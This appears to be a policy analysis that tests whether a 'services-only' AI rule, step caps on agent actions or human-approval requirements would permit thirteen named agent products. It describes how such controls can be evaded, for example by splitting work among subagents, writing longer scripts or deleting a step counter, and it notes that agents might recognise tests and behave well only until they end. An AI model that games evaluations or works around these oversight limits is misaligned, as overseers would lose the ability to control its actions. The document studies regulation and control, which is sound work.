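*OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* reported that ChatGPT Work's scheduled and event-triggered tasks can keep going while the user is away, which takes it partway towards an agent that doesn't stop. Booking one appointment at the licence office counts as a service. An instruction to check every morning for an earlier appointment might run forever, so it would need an end date to count.

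Usage caps limit an agent less than they seem to. ChatGPT agent launched with caps of 400 messages a month for Pro users and 40 for other paying subscribers (iClarified, 2025). But a single message could start a long job, and customers could buy more usage with credits, which made the caps closer to a price than a limit.

Browser agents also spend money on things other than computing. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI suggested asking the agent to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The request makes the result clear enough but doesn't set a price, so an agent could spend $30 or $300 and still have followed it. ChatGPT Work and Comet count as services when they do ordinary web tasks, but when they make purchases, they count only if something sets a maximum price.

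It is unclear whether Anthropic's computer-use product counts as a service, because the customer builds the agent around Anthropic's model. The same product could fill in one form or watch a screen for a year, and telling which would require seeing the customer's code and instructions.

Deep research easily counts as a service, since it writes one report and stops. Kosmos has the clearest time limit in the sample, twelve hours, but a scientist can give it an objective as broad as they like. Readers of the services model disagreed about such cases in the comments under Shah's summary. Peter McCluskey, who had also reviewed Drexler's report, thought that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to be safe and that he wanted people to break it into narrower tasks. Shah thought a system for making plans would count as a service.

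Shah's reading fits Kosmos better. A scientist may ask it about curing cancer, but it returns a set of reports within twelve hours, so the criterion permits it. Meeting the criterion is little evidence that the reports' contents are safe. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why a bounded planning service couldn't answer the cancer question with a plan that involved human extinction. The three bounds don't prevent this, because they limit how the system produces the plan, not what the plan contains.

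### Persistent agents

OpenAI's own descriptions make a dot hard to defend as a service under this criterion. *Introducing dots* calls dots always-on agents "built to handle everything", which is far from a bounded result. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that they take on ongoing responsibility. According to *Getting started with your dot*, a dot also starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, learns how its user likes to work and can make progress between conversations. It continues unless the user pauses it, which they can do at any time.

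The same help page suggests asking a dot to prepare a presentation and to update the slides as new information comes in. The rule would permit the first task and ban the second, though both are part of the same project.

Work that nobody requested is even harder to assess. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) relays OpenAI's story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Sending one invoice is a small, finished job, but a regulator would have no instruction to read. The closest thing to an instruction is whatever the tester said when setting up the dot, and that arrangement has no end. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots do their background research with read-only tools. This limits what an unrequested search can change, but not how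 long the searching continues.

Spending limits on dots are not yet settled. Keverenge reported that usage in the first month would not count towards the allowances of eligible plans. Billing for Enterprise customers will start on 14 January 2027 instead of 18 November 2026, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026). Until then, those customers will have no bill for dots to show a regulator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that dots need a lot of computing power, which gives the company a commercial reason to set limits.

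Even a firm monthly allowance would cap total use only for a job that ends soon, such as this week. An assistant that runs for years would get a new allowance every month, so its rate of use would be limited but its total would not.

Muse fails for the same reasons. OpenClaw fails too, and it has no company plan that could cap its use, so its user has to set any limits. Both controls pass.

### Agents as a class of service

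Nine of the thirteen products pass, and all nine are AI agents. This fits Drexler's abstract, which describes agents as "a class of service-providing products". He also listed developing stable, task-oriented agents among the things AI services would do. Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, likewise wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services may or may not be agents.

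The three bounds therefore separate short assignments from open-ended ones, whatever kind of system does the work. They can also exclude software that few people would call an agent, such as a spam filter. A spam filter follows a standing instruction with no end date or final result, so if OpenClaw fails because its assignment never ends, the spam filter does too.

A legislator could fix this by applying the bounds only to systems that choose their own actions. The law would then ban agents with open-ended assignments and permit other agents. That rule is coherent and probably more useful than a ban on all agents, but it would no longer limit AI to services.

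Combinations of services are a more serious problem. Ngo thought that a service that allocates work to other services would probably need arbitrarily long episodes, because it would have to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guessed that Drexler would describe this overseer as itself made up of bounded services. Each part could then count as a service while the whole ran a company indefinitely, which is the argument about hourly runs on a larger scale. Ngo expected businesses to remove people who no longer improved on the AI's decisions, and perhaps to give the combined system a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". By his account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

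Ngo also complained that "service" is fuzzy and may stop making sense as AI becomes more powerful. Courts applying a statute could partly fix this. Tax courts sometimes treat a series of linked steps as one transaction if the parties split it up to avoid tax, and a court could treat linked AI jobs the same way. It would need logs that show which job started which.

### How large can a bound be?

Strictly speaking, any finite limit is a bound, so a job with a budget of $10 billion and a deadline in 2100 has bounded resources and bounded time. So does every job on a computer that will one day break down. Shah's exception matters here because the later the deadline, the more likely it is that seizing resources will produce a net benefit before then. A large enough bound therefore provides almost none of the safety that Drexler hoped to get from bounds.

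A law could set numerical limits, as it does for driving speed. It might allow an agent to work for up to 24 hours and use up to $500 of computing on any one instruction. A regulator could then answer the second and third questions largely from a log and a bill. But the choice of limits would determine which products the law allowed, and in what form. Kosmos could do its longest runs under a 24-hour limit but would have to cut them short under an 8-hour limit.

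Elapsed time is also a poor measure of work because agents can run in parallel, as they do in Kosmos. A hundred agents working for twelve hours do as much as one agent working for fifty days, so a time limit would have to count the agents' combined time.

A limit in dollars would allow more work as AI becomes cheaper, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it to hold the permitted amount of work constant. OpenAI told Ortiz that efficiency improvements had let it add dots to the Plus plan at no extra cost.

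If a customer can start a new job as soon as the old one ends, a 24-hour limit mostly just requires the customer to restart the agent each day. Clearing the agent's memory between jobs would make the limit more meaningful, but a coding agent can still resume a job by reading the code and its history in the repository, which nobody can delete without deleting the work.

The law can't use a number to answer the first question, what the job should deliver, but it could require the user to write down what counts as done, as users of Claude Code's goal-based loop already do. Most coding and research products could easily add a short form for entering this, a deadline and a budget before the agent starts. A persistent agent could comply only if its work were split into separate assignments, each of which a person had to approve and renew.

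The verdicts below use the ordinary meaning of "bounded", without statutory numbers. Nine products are permitted, three are prohibited and one is unclear.

| Product | Bounded result? | Bounded resources? | Bounded time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Yes, the software job | Yes, its own cloud machine | Yes, ends with the job | Permitted |
| Claude Code | Yes, the requested change | Yes, but with wide access to the user's computer | Yes, ends with the job | Permitted |
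| Codex | Yes, the requested change | Yes, the task's workspace | Yes, ends with the job | Permitted |
| Copilot's coding agent | Yes, one proposed change | Yes, the assigned repository | Yes, ends with the proposal | Permitted |
| Cursor, now Grok Build | Yes, the requested change | Yes, the user's project | Yes, ends with the job | Permitted |
| Computer use (Anthropic) | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | Unclear |
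| Operator and ChatGPT agent, now ChatGPT Work | Yes, for example one booking | Yes, if purchases have a maximum price | Yes, unless the user schedules it without an end date | Permitted |
| Comet | Yes, the requested web task | Yes, if purchases have a maximum price | Yes, ends with the task | Permitted |
| Deep research | Yes, one report | Yes, research for one report | Yes, ends with the report | Permitted |
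| Kosmos | Yes, a set of reports | Yes, one run on the supplied data and published papers | Yes, up to twelve hours | Permitted |
| Dots | No | Only a rate, on plans with usage limits | No | Prohibited |
| Muse | No | No total | No | Prohibited |
| OpenClaw | No | Only if the user sets a limit | No | Prohibited |
| Control: code autocomplete | Yes, a few words or lines | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Control: chatbot without tools | Yes, one answer | Yes | Yes | Permitted |

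## How many steps may a product take on its own?

If each tool call counts as a step, a cap of 10 steps would prohibit all thirteen products in the test sample, while a cap of 1,000 would clearly prohibit only Kosmos. The definition of a step matters as much as the size of the cap, because the same coding session can count as 15, 111 or a few million steps. Even so, a step cap is easier to write into a statute than the bounded-task criterion, because software can count steps but a person has to judge whether a result is bounded.

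### A limit that grows one step at a time

The cap tested here comes from *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a 2025 paper by Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research in Tokyo. It is meant to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Developers can leave obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, out of the actions an agent may take. Each remaining action is harmless in normal circumstances, and a few in a row probably are too. But nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of them are harmless together when an agent has picked them to serve its goal, so Osogami would prohibit sequences that long.

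Under the rule, a run is acceptable if its existential risk is low, and strongly acceptable if the risk is very low. Runs of length T become acceptable once there is enough evidence that all runs of length T − 1 are strongly acceptable, whatever state the world is in when they start. So if regulators have good evidence that 100-step runs carry very low risk, agents may take 101 steps.

This reasoning assumes that a run of T − 1 steps leaves the world in a safe state and that no single action taken from a safe state causes a catastrophe. Together, these assumptions imply that a run of T steps is low-risk, but not very low-risk, so they don't justify raising the limit again until people have used agents at the current limit for a while and seen nothing go wrong. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 one step at a time would take 900 increases, or about 17 years at one a week. Osogami intends the rule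 to slow the growth of autonomy, though a government could choose larger increments.

Osogami generalizes the idea in an appendix. An unknown function g measures the danger of a run z, and the run is acceptable when g(z) ≤ 0. Osogami assumes that g differs between two runs by no more than the distance between them. If a run has a safety margin of ε, meaning g(z) ≤ −ε, then every run within distance ε of it is acceptable. The regulator chooses the set of known safe runs, how to measure distance, and the margin. In one example, the safe runs are all those of up to 1,000 actions, distance is the difference in length, and the margin is one, so the rule would permit a run of 1,001 actions.

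Length is a crude measure of the distance between runs. Any two ten-step runs are at distance zero, so the formula treats them as equally dangerous, even if one fixes a bug and the other deletes a company's backups. The evidence therefore has to cover all runs of a given length, which no test can do. An agent with 20 tools can call them in about 10 trillion different ten-step sequences, even ignoring what it types into each one. In practice, tests would cover only a sample of these runs, and Osogami also warns that agents may recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

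Under one version of the scheme, a developer would file three things with a regulator before releasing an agent:

- The action space describes what the agent may do on its own.
- The autonomy limit is the longest run allowed before a person has to intervene, with an explanation of how the developer defines and measures length.
- The safety evidence consists of past records, tests and evaluations showing that shorter runs are safe.

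Some coding agents might fail on the first item, however few steps they take. Osogami considers an agent unfit for release if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure its individual actions are safe. Claude Code, Devin and OpenClaw can all use a command line, which accepts almost any instruction a computer can carry out. A strict regulator could reject them for that reason alone. The verdicts here are based only on the number of steps, on the assumption that the regulator accepts the action space.

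To enforce the limit, the agent would count its own actions and shut down when it reached the maximum, and the law would punish developers who cheated. This could work for a product that runs on a company's servers, but it is less promising for OpenClaw, whose users can read the code and delete the counter.

### Why not limit computing power?

Existing rules more often set thresholds for computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well, and would keep it as one part of regulation. However, a limit on training compute doesn't cover the improvement an agent can get by computing for longer while it works, for example by searching through many possible plans.

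A limit on inference compute, the computing an agent does in use, might fill the gap, but Osogami objects that researchers know much less about how abilities grow with inference compute. Several people could also each run the same agent on the same problem within the limit, and one of the copies might find a dangerous shortcut. It is unclear where one run ends, since an agent can store results and use them in the next. An agent that keeps learning can also train itself to do in one step what used to require a long search.

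Most of these objections also apply to step caps. Several people can each run an agent for 100 steps, stored notes can carry work from one run to the next, and an agent that learns may achieve more with each step. The better argument for counting actions is that an agent affects the world through its actions, and its software can detect them directly. A regulator doesn't need to know what the model was computing or monitor the whole world for signs of danger.

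### How long products run today

Most Claude Code runs are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each run from the start of work on a prompt until Claude Code finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

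*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from programmers who agreed to publish their sessions with coding agents. In the September 2026 version of the data, the median Claude Code run lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These programmers were early adopters working on public projects, so they may not be typical.

A time limit is a poor substitute for a step limit, because a faster model takes more steps per minute and subagents can work at the same time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counted actions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Prompts from novices typically led to about five actions and those from experts in the task to 12, so a low cap would restrict experts most.

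A cap also affects the longest run in a session more than the average one. Anthropic (2025) examined its own employees' use of Claude Code and found that the longest unbroken series of tool calls in a transcript averaged 9.8 calls in February 2025 and 21.2 that August. Many sessions would therefore already have hit a cap of 10 calls in 2025.

Anthropic's 2026 figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person gives prompts. The longest runs tend to happen outside such sessions, and the evidence for them comes mostly from the agents' makers. *OpenAI's Rebranded Codex Promises to Work for Hours on Its Own* (Torres, 2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI was marketing Codex as able to work independently for "hours if needed". The *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026) reports that in one week that August, Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic each extended how long a coding agent could run unattended.

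Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes sessions with a 48-hour time limit in which Claude designed proteins to bind to several targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the company gave the models a long prompt and then let them work autonomously. Anthropic also reports that Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

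In the largest of these runs, Claude agents found a previously unknown group of enzymes with only high-level direction from scientists, according to Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026). *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) put the number of agents at around 950, and *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that they searched DNA databases for 21 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that comes to almost 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of continuous work by one agent.

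Hunt also reported the doubts of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, where a team had made a similar finding. Mestre suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Under a step cap, the amount of human guidance would be a legal question, because every human intervention starts a new run. None of these reports gives the number of steps, which a regulator would need.

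### One coding session, counted three ways

Baumann and colleagues recorded 1,996,558 tool calls in almost 18,000 coding sessions, an average of about 111 per session. In an earlier release of the same data, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counted 355,942 tool calls in 5,851 sessions, or about 61 per session. Sessions may have become longer between the two releases, though the mix of agents and projects also changed.

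A real session contains about 13 prompts, so the average run is about nine tool calls. To see how a cap would affect work that a programmer hands over completely, we can suppose that the programmer puts all the session's instructions into one prompt and leaves. The session is then a single run of 111 tool calls.

Baumann and colleagues found that when an agent writes nearly all the code, a session uses a median of 2.7 million tokens for every 100 lines the programmer keeps. Much of this is input, because the agent loop keeps resending its growing record. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) likewise found that input tokens drive the cost of coding agents, which used 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task.

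A token cap would also prohibit chatbots, one of the controls, which a services-only rule should permit. With a cap of 10 tokens, a chatbot could barely finish a sentence, and with a cap of 1,000 it could not write a long essay. Its effect on agents would be unpredictable. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites evidence that an agent given the same prompt twice can use 30 times as many tokens on one attempt as on the other. Osogami suggests not counting tokens because they are too fine-grained.

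The session had 111 tool calls, which is over a cap of 100 but far below a cap of 1,000. A tool call is closer to what people mean by a step, but developers can change the number of calls without changing the work. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a robot agent needed 17 calls to the model to complete a task when it moved one step per call, but only six for the same task when it wrote short programs that combined several actions. A legal cap of 10 model calls would prohibit the first run and permit the second.

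A log of tool calls has the same weakness. More than 45% of the calls in the data from Baumann and colleagues are commands typed into a command line, and one command can start a script that changes a thousand files. A low cap would encourage developers to have the model write longer scripts, which are harder for a person to follow than a series of small actions.

The third method counts only actions that change something outside the machine. Osogami suggests something similar, a count limited to actions with tangible effects, such as requests to other software or interactions with people. In the coding data, about 14% of calls belong to categories that might reach the outside world:

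- 10.5% are commands to Git, which records versions of code, or to GitHub.
- 1.6% are network commands.
- 1.4% use tools that the user has connected.
- 0.3% search or fetch web pages.

That makes about 15 of the 111 calls. The true number is probably much lower, because many Git commands affect only the local copy and a web search only reads. An agent that only uploads its finished work might make one or two outside changes. Some other commands could also reach outside systems, so 15 is not a strict maximum.

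| What counts as a step | Steps in the session | Cap of 10 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | About 2.7 million per 100 lines kept | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Tool calls | About 111 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Permitted |
| Actions that change something outside the machine | About 15 or fewer (estimate) | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted |

Counting only outside changes would leave out harmless work such as reading files, but it would also leave out most of what worried Osogami. An agent could plan for a week, take nine well-chosen actions and stay under a cap of 10. Counting only irreversible actions would leave out even more. Anthropic had Claude assess almost a million tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a session of 111 calls would contain about one irreversible action, and a cap would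 do little to limit the damage it could cause.

Someone also has to count the steps, and the company that supplies the model often can't. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to tell which of a customer's separate requests belong to the same session. The duty would therefore fall on whoever runs the harness, which for Anthropic's computer-use product is the customer.

### Teams of agents

A cap on each agent would be easy to avoid by splitting the work among more agents. Many products already split work this way. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code gave at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions. In Claude Science, Anthropic's research workbench, a coordinating agent creates specialist subagents and a reviewer checks their citations and calculations, according to R&D World.

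Osogami would count the whole team's actions together. Each action is a point in a diagram, with an arrow to any later action that depends on it. One agent working alone produces a line. If it passes its results to two others, the line branches into a tree, and if the agents then combine their work, the branches join and form a graph. The same rule applies, but to the graph's size instead of the line's length. A graph of N actions is acceptable once there is enough evidence that all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable.

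Counting actions across a whole team instead of per agent can make a large difference. If a coordinator takes five actions and then gives work to 20 subagents that take 40 each, every agent stays well under a cap of 100. But the team takes 805 actions in total, which would break a cap of 100 and comply with a cap of 1,000. The 950 agents that searched DNA databases would together have broken even a cap of 1,000 if each had taken two actions.

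A central coordinator can add up these actions. If there is no coordinator, Osogami would have the agents report their actions to one another, which works only if they know they are cooperating. Osogami admits to having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

For example, one company's coding agent might publish a useful program, and another company's agent might find it and build on it. Each developer would have a complete log of its own agent's actions but no reason to look for the other's. If a law treated agents as a team whenever they shared a program or website, a great many unrelated agents would belong to one huge graph, and any workable cap would prohibit all of them. A narrower test, such as a common owner or a common instruction, would be practical but would miss cases like this example.

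### Verdicts at three caps

A developer can bring any agent below a cap by adding a counter that stops it, so the useful test is whether the product could still do its ordinary work within the cap. A product is permitted if nearly all its ordinary runs fit under the cap, prohibited if most of its useful work doesn't fit, and unclear if the work falls on both sides or depends too much on the user. The count covers tool calls by all the agents on a job between one human intervention and the next, leaving aside for now what qualifies as an intervention.

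Benchmark runs give a rough idea of how many steps a coding agent needs to complete a job. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports 20 to 40 tool calls per attempt for most of the models tested. Bolin's account of Codex mentions hundreds of calls for one request, so a cap of 100 would interrupt some ordinary jobs. A cap of 1,000 would leave plenty of room. One of the longest sessions in the benchmark *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) took more than 1,000 steps, but it included 27 user messages, an average of about 37 steps per message.

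The other estimates come from simple examples. A web form with 12 fields takes 24 actions if the agent has to click on each field and then type. A report on heat-pump subsidies in the European Union's 27 countries takes 81 calls if deep research makes one search and opens two pages for each country. Kosmos would make 1,440 calls in twelve hours at two a minute, and it probably makes far more because it runs many agents in parallel.

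Persistent agents reach any cap if people leave them alone for long enough. OpenClaw runs a check every half hour by default, so at three tool calls per check it would make 144 a day. It would pass 10 calls on the fourth check, 100 after about 17 hours and 1,000 after about a week. A user who gave it a new instruction every day would keep it below 1,000, but one who went on holiday might not. The estimates for Dots and Muse assume a similar level of activity.

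Coding agents may develop in the same direction. A member of Anthropic's Claude Tag team told the programmer Simon Willison that the product can watch a workplace chat channel for bug reports and propose fixes "for the lifetime of the channel".

The step cap and the earlier bounded-task criterion differ most on Kosmos. The bounded-task criterion permits Kosmos because its work has a clear end, but the step cap bans it because it takes too many steps to reach that end.

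| Product | Tool calls in an ordinary run | Cap of 10 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 20 to several hundred (estimate) | Prohibited | Unclear | Permitted |
| Claude Code | About 10 on average, sometimes over 100 (measured) | Prohibited | Unclear | Permitted |
| Codex | 20 to several hundred (estimate) | Prohibited | Unclear | Permitted |
| Copilot's coding agent | 20 to several hundred (estimate) | Prohibited | Unclear | Permitted |
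| Cursor, now Grok Build | 20 to several hundred (estimate) | Prohibited | Unclear | Permitted |
| Computer use (Anthropic) | Over 10; the rest depends on the customer (estimate) | Prohibited | Unclear | Unclear |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent, now ChatGPT Work | 20 to 60 for a booking (estimate) | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
| Comet | 20 to 60 for a web task (estimate) | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
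| Deep research | 30 to 200 (estimate) | Prohibited | Unclear | Permitted |
| Kosmos | Over 1,000 (estimate) | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Dots | Over 100 a day without an intervention (estimate) | Prohibited | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Muse | Over 100 a day without an intervention (estimate) | Prohibited | Prohibited | Unclear |
| OpenClaw | About 144 a day without an intervention (estimate) | Prohibited | Prohibited | Unclear |
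| Control: code autocomplete | None | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Control: chatbot without tools | None | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

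## Does human approval keep a product on the permitted side?

Human approval keeps a product on the permitted side only while the product is kept in a setting that requires it. Claude Code passes in manual mode, where a person approves nearly every change, but fails in auto mode, where a second model gives the approval. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. None of the thirteen products clearly passes in the settings its maker ships or recommends.

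Under this criterion, an AI system is a service if a person decides what it does and an agent if it decides for itself. This addresses the fear of losing control more directly than a limit on tasks or steps does, but it doesn't depend on how long a job lasts. An always-on personal agent that asked for approval before every action would be legal, while a coding agent that fixed one bug without asking would be banned. The bounded-task criterion would give the opposite result in both cases.

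### Five levels of autonomy

A product can ask for approval of every action, some actions, or none. The AI Agent Index takes its autonomy scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and treats it as separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

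In the web edition, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, they imagine one agent researching and writing a report at each level:

- At Level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarizes a document, and takes no action unless the user calls on it.
- At Level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part at any time.
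- At Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for advice, such as which literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- At Level 4, the user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- At Level 5, the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise affect the work.

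"Approver" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Someone who approves every command supervises much more closely than Level 4 requires and fits Level 2 better. The other labels can mislead too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one in which the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A statute that permitted "consultant" systems would have to specify whether the consultant was the AI or the user.

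A bigger problem for a legislator is that Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If one agent checked every action of another, the second could count as Level 2 with no human involved. That definition is reasonable for describing teams of agents, but a law meant to preserve human control would have to say that the user is human.

Organizations have started to adopt the scale anyway. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that organizations build for themselves, uses the scale's five levels and calls for stricter governance at higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such a scale can support regulation.

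### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which are closer to something a regulator could use. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A government agency, a non-profit or a company could issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The issuer would run private tests before deciding.

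They suggest testing an agent by first giving it a set of tasks with nobody to help. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at Level 5. If not, a standby user starts giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. This measures how much help an agent needs, whereas a services-only rule depends on how much help it has to ask for. An agent that never asks anybody anything and often fails might not succeed in any round, so it would get no level.

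Any change to the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to reapply, although minor updates could go through faster. An issuer would have to work very quickly to keep up with products that change as often as OpenAI's.

Certifying the highest level also means judging a product by its most autonomous setting. Claude Code would get a certificate for Level 4 or 5 even if a customer never left manual mode. If the law permitted only Levels 1 to 3, Anthropic would have to remove any mode above Level 3 or sell a version without those modes.

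### A legal definition from 1999

American law already has a definition based on human review. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that most states have enacted, defines an "electronic agent". As worded in a Maine bill, it is a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual".

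This definition covers a huge amount of ordinary software, including out-of-office replies, spam filters, online shops' order systems and programs that pay the electricity bill every month. A chatbot without tools probably qualifies too, since it responds to a typed message and nobody reviews the answer before it appears. Code autocomplete might fall outside the definition because the programmer has to accept each suggestion, but the words "in part" make even that doubtful. All thirteen products would be electronic agents in any setting that lets them do useful work. Claude Code, for example, can read a project's files without asking even in manual mode.

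The definition's breadth is harmless in the Act itself, which lets people make contracts through electronic agents rather than banning them. Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, the section of the state's law on such contracts, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. A ban that used the same definition would prohibit much of the internet.

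The word "individual" in the definition is worth copying, though, because it rules out review by another program. Feng and colleagues allow such review, and the difference matters a great deal for today's coding agents.

### What the permission settings do

The strictest common settings require a person's approval for almost every action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Codex has a read-only setting in which it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Both settings fit Level 2, because the agent proposes each action but the user can refuse it, redirect the agent or do the work instead.

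Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which it researches the job and proposes changes without editing the source code. The user can edit the plan before approving it. One approval option also starts auto mode, so the user can authorize hours of work with a single keypress. It is debatable whether the user has then decided what the agent does. They chose the general approach, but a plan to "update the payment code" doesn't specify which commands the agent will run.

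Under a looser kind of setting, the agent needs approval only for risky actions. Codex works this way by default, using a sandbox, which is a set of technical limits on what its commands can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex can edit files and run routine commands within its workspace, but must ask before going beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, the 111-call coding session used to test the step caps would produce about eight approval requests. This setting is Level 4 because the person approves only exceptions.

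Products that operate websites also tend to ask for approval only before risky actions, but they can't rely on a sandbox in the same way. At Operator's launch, Futurism quoted OpenAI as saying that the product "should ask for approval" before submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI later told Sherwood News that it had trained ChatGPT agent to ask before tasks with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks like banking.

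A model trained to ask for approval may not always do so, because it first has to recognize that an action is consequential. Feng and colleagues list recognizing such actions as an unsolved problem at Level 4. A sandbox, by contrast, blocks an action however the model classifies it. A product that usually asks for approval doesn't meet a legal requirement to always ask.

Payments are easier to control because the payment system can enforce human approval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reported that a dot can buy something only after a Face ID check for that purchase. This check would be hard for a program to pass on its user's behalf. But it covers only purchases, and a dot can do a lot of damage with email alone.

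Automatic approval replaces the person with another AI system. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them in the project folder need no review, and a second model, called the classifier, checks most other actions. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to live systems. It also stops Claude from starting another agent that would run without human approval or a sandbox. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

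A user can tell Claude not to deploy anything before they have reviewed it, and the classifier will enforce this. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens the record of a long session. The user would have to write a permanent rule to be sure the restriction stays in place.

Codex has a similar setting, auto-review, which isn't the default. According to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language page on permissions, users of the desktop app must enable auto-review in the settings before they can select it. OpenClaw has five modes for running commands on its user's machine, from blocking them all to running them without prompts. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends the automatic mode for coding agents. In that mode, a reviewing program decides about commands that aren't on an approved list and asks a person only if it can't safely approve them.

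Automatic approval still belongs at Level 4, because a person occasionally has to answer a question. Settings that skip review altogether, such as bypass permissions mode in Claude Code and full access in Codex, are close to Level 5. The user can still interrupt either product, which an observer in the strict sense couldn't do.

An agent running unattended in the cloud may have nobody to ask for approval until it finishes the work. GitHub's Copilot agent works alone and then proposes a change for a person to review. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so someone else has to approve it. By default, a person must also give approval before Copilot's change can trigger the project's automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets.

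GitHub has made both checks optional. Administrators can let the workflows run without approval (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Since September, they have also been able to count an approval from Copilot's code reviewer towards the required number. That setting is off by default, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) mentions no exception for code that Copilot wrote.

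These settings also affect step caps, because a cap limits the number of actions between human interventions. Suppose a long job has the same proportions as OpenAI's snapshot. If a person reviews the 720 requests, there are about 14 actions between interventions. If a second agent reviews them, as it did in the snapshot, only three requests reach a person, about one every 3,300 actions. The job would fit under a cap of 100 if a person reviewed the requests, but would exceed a cap of 1,000 if the second agent did.

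### How people use the settings

When Claude Code still asked for approval by default, many people turned the requests off. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People who keep using a tool that long may have been more trusting to begin with, so experience may not explain the whole increase.

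Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That kind of supervision wouldn't satisfy a rule that a person must decide before the product acts.

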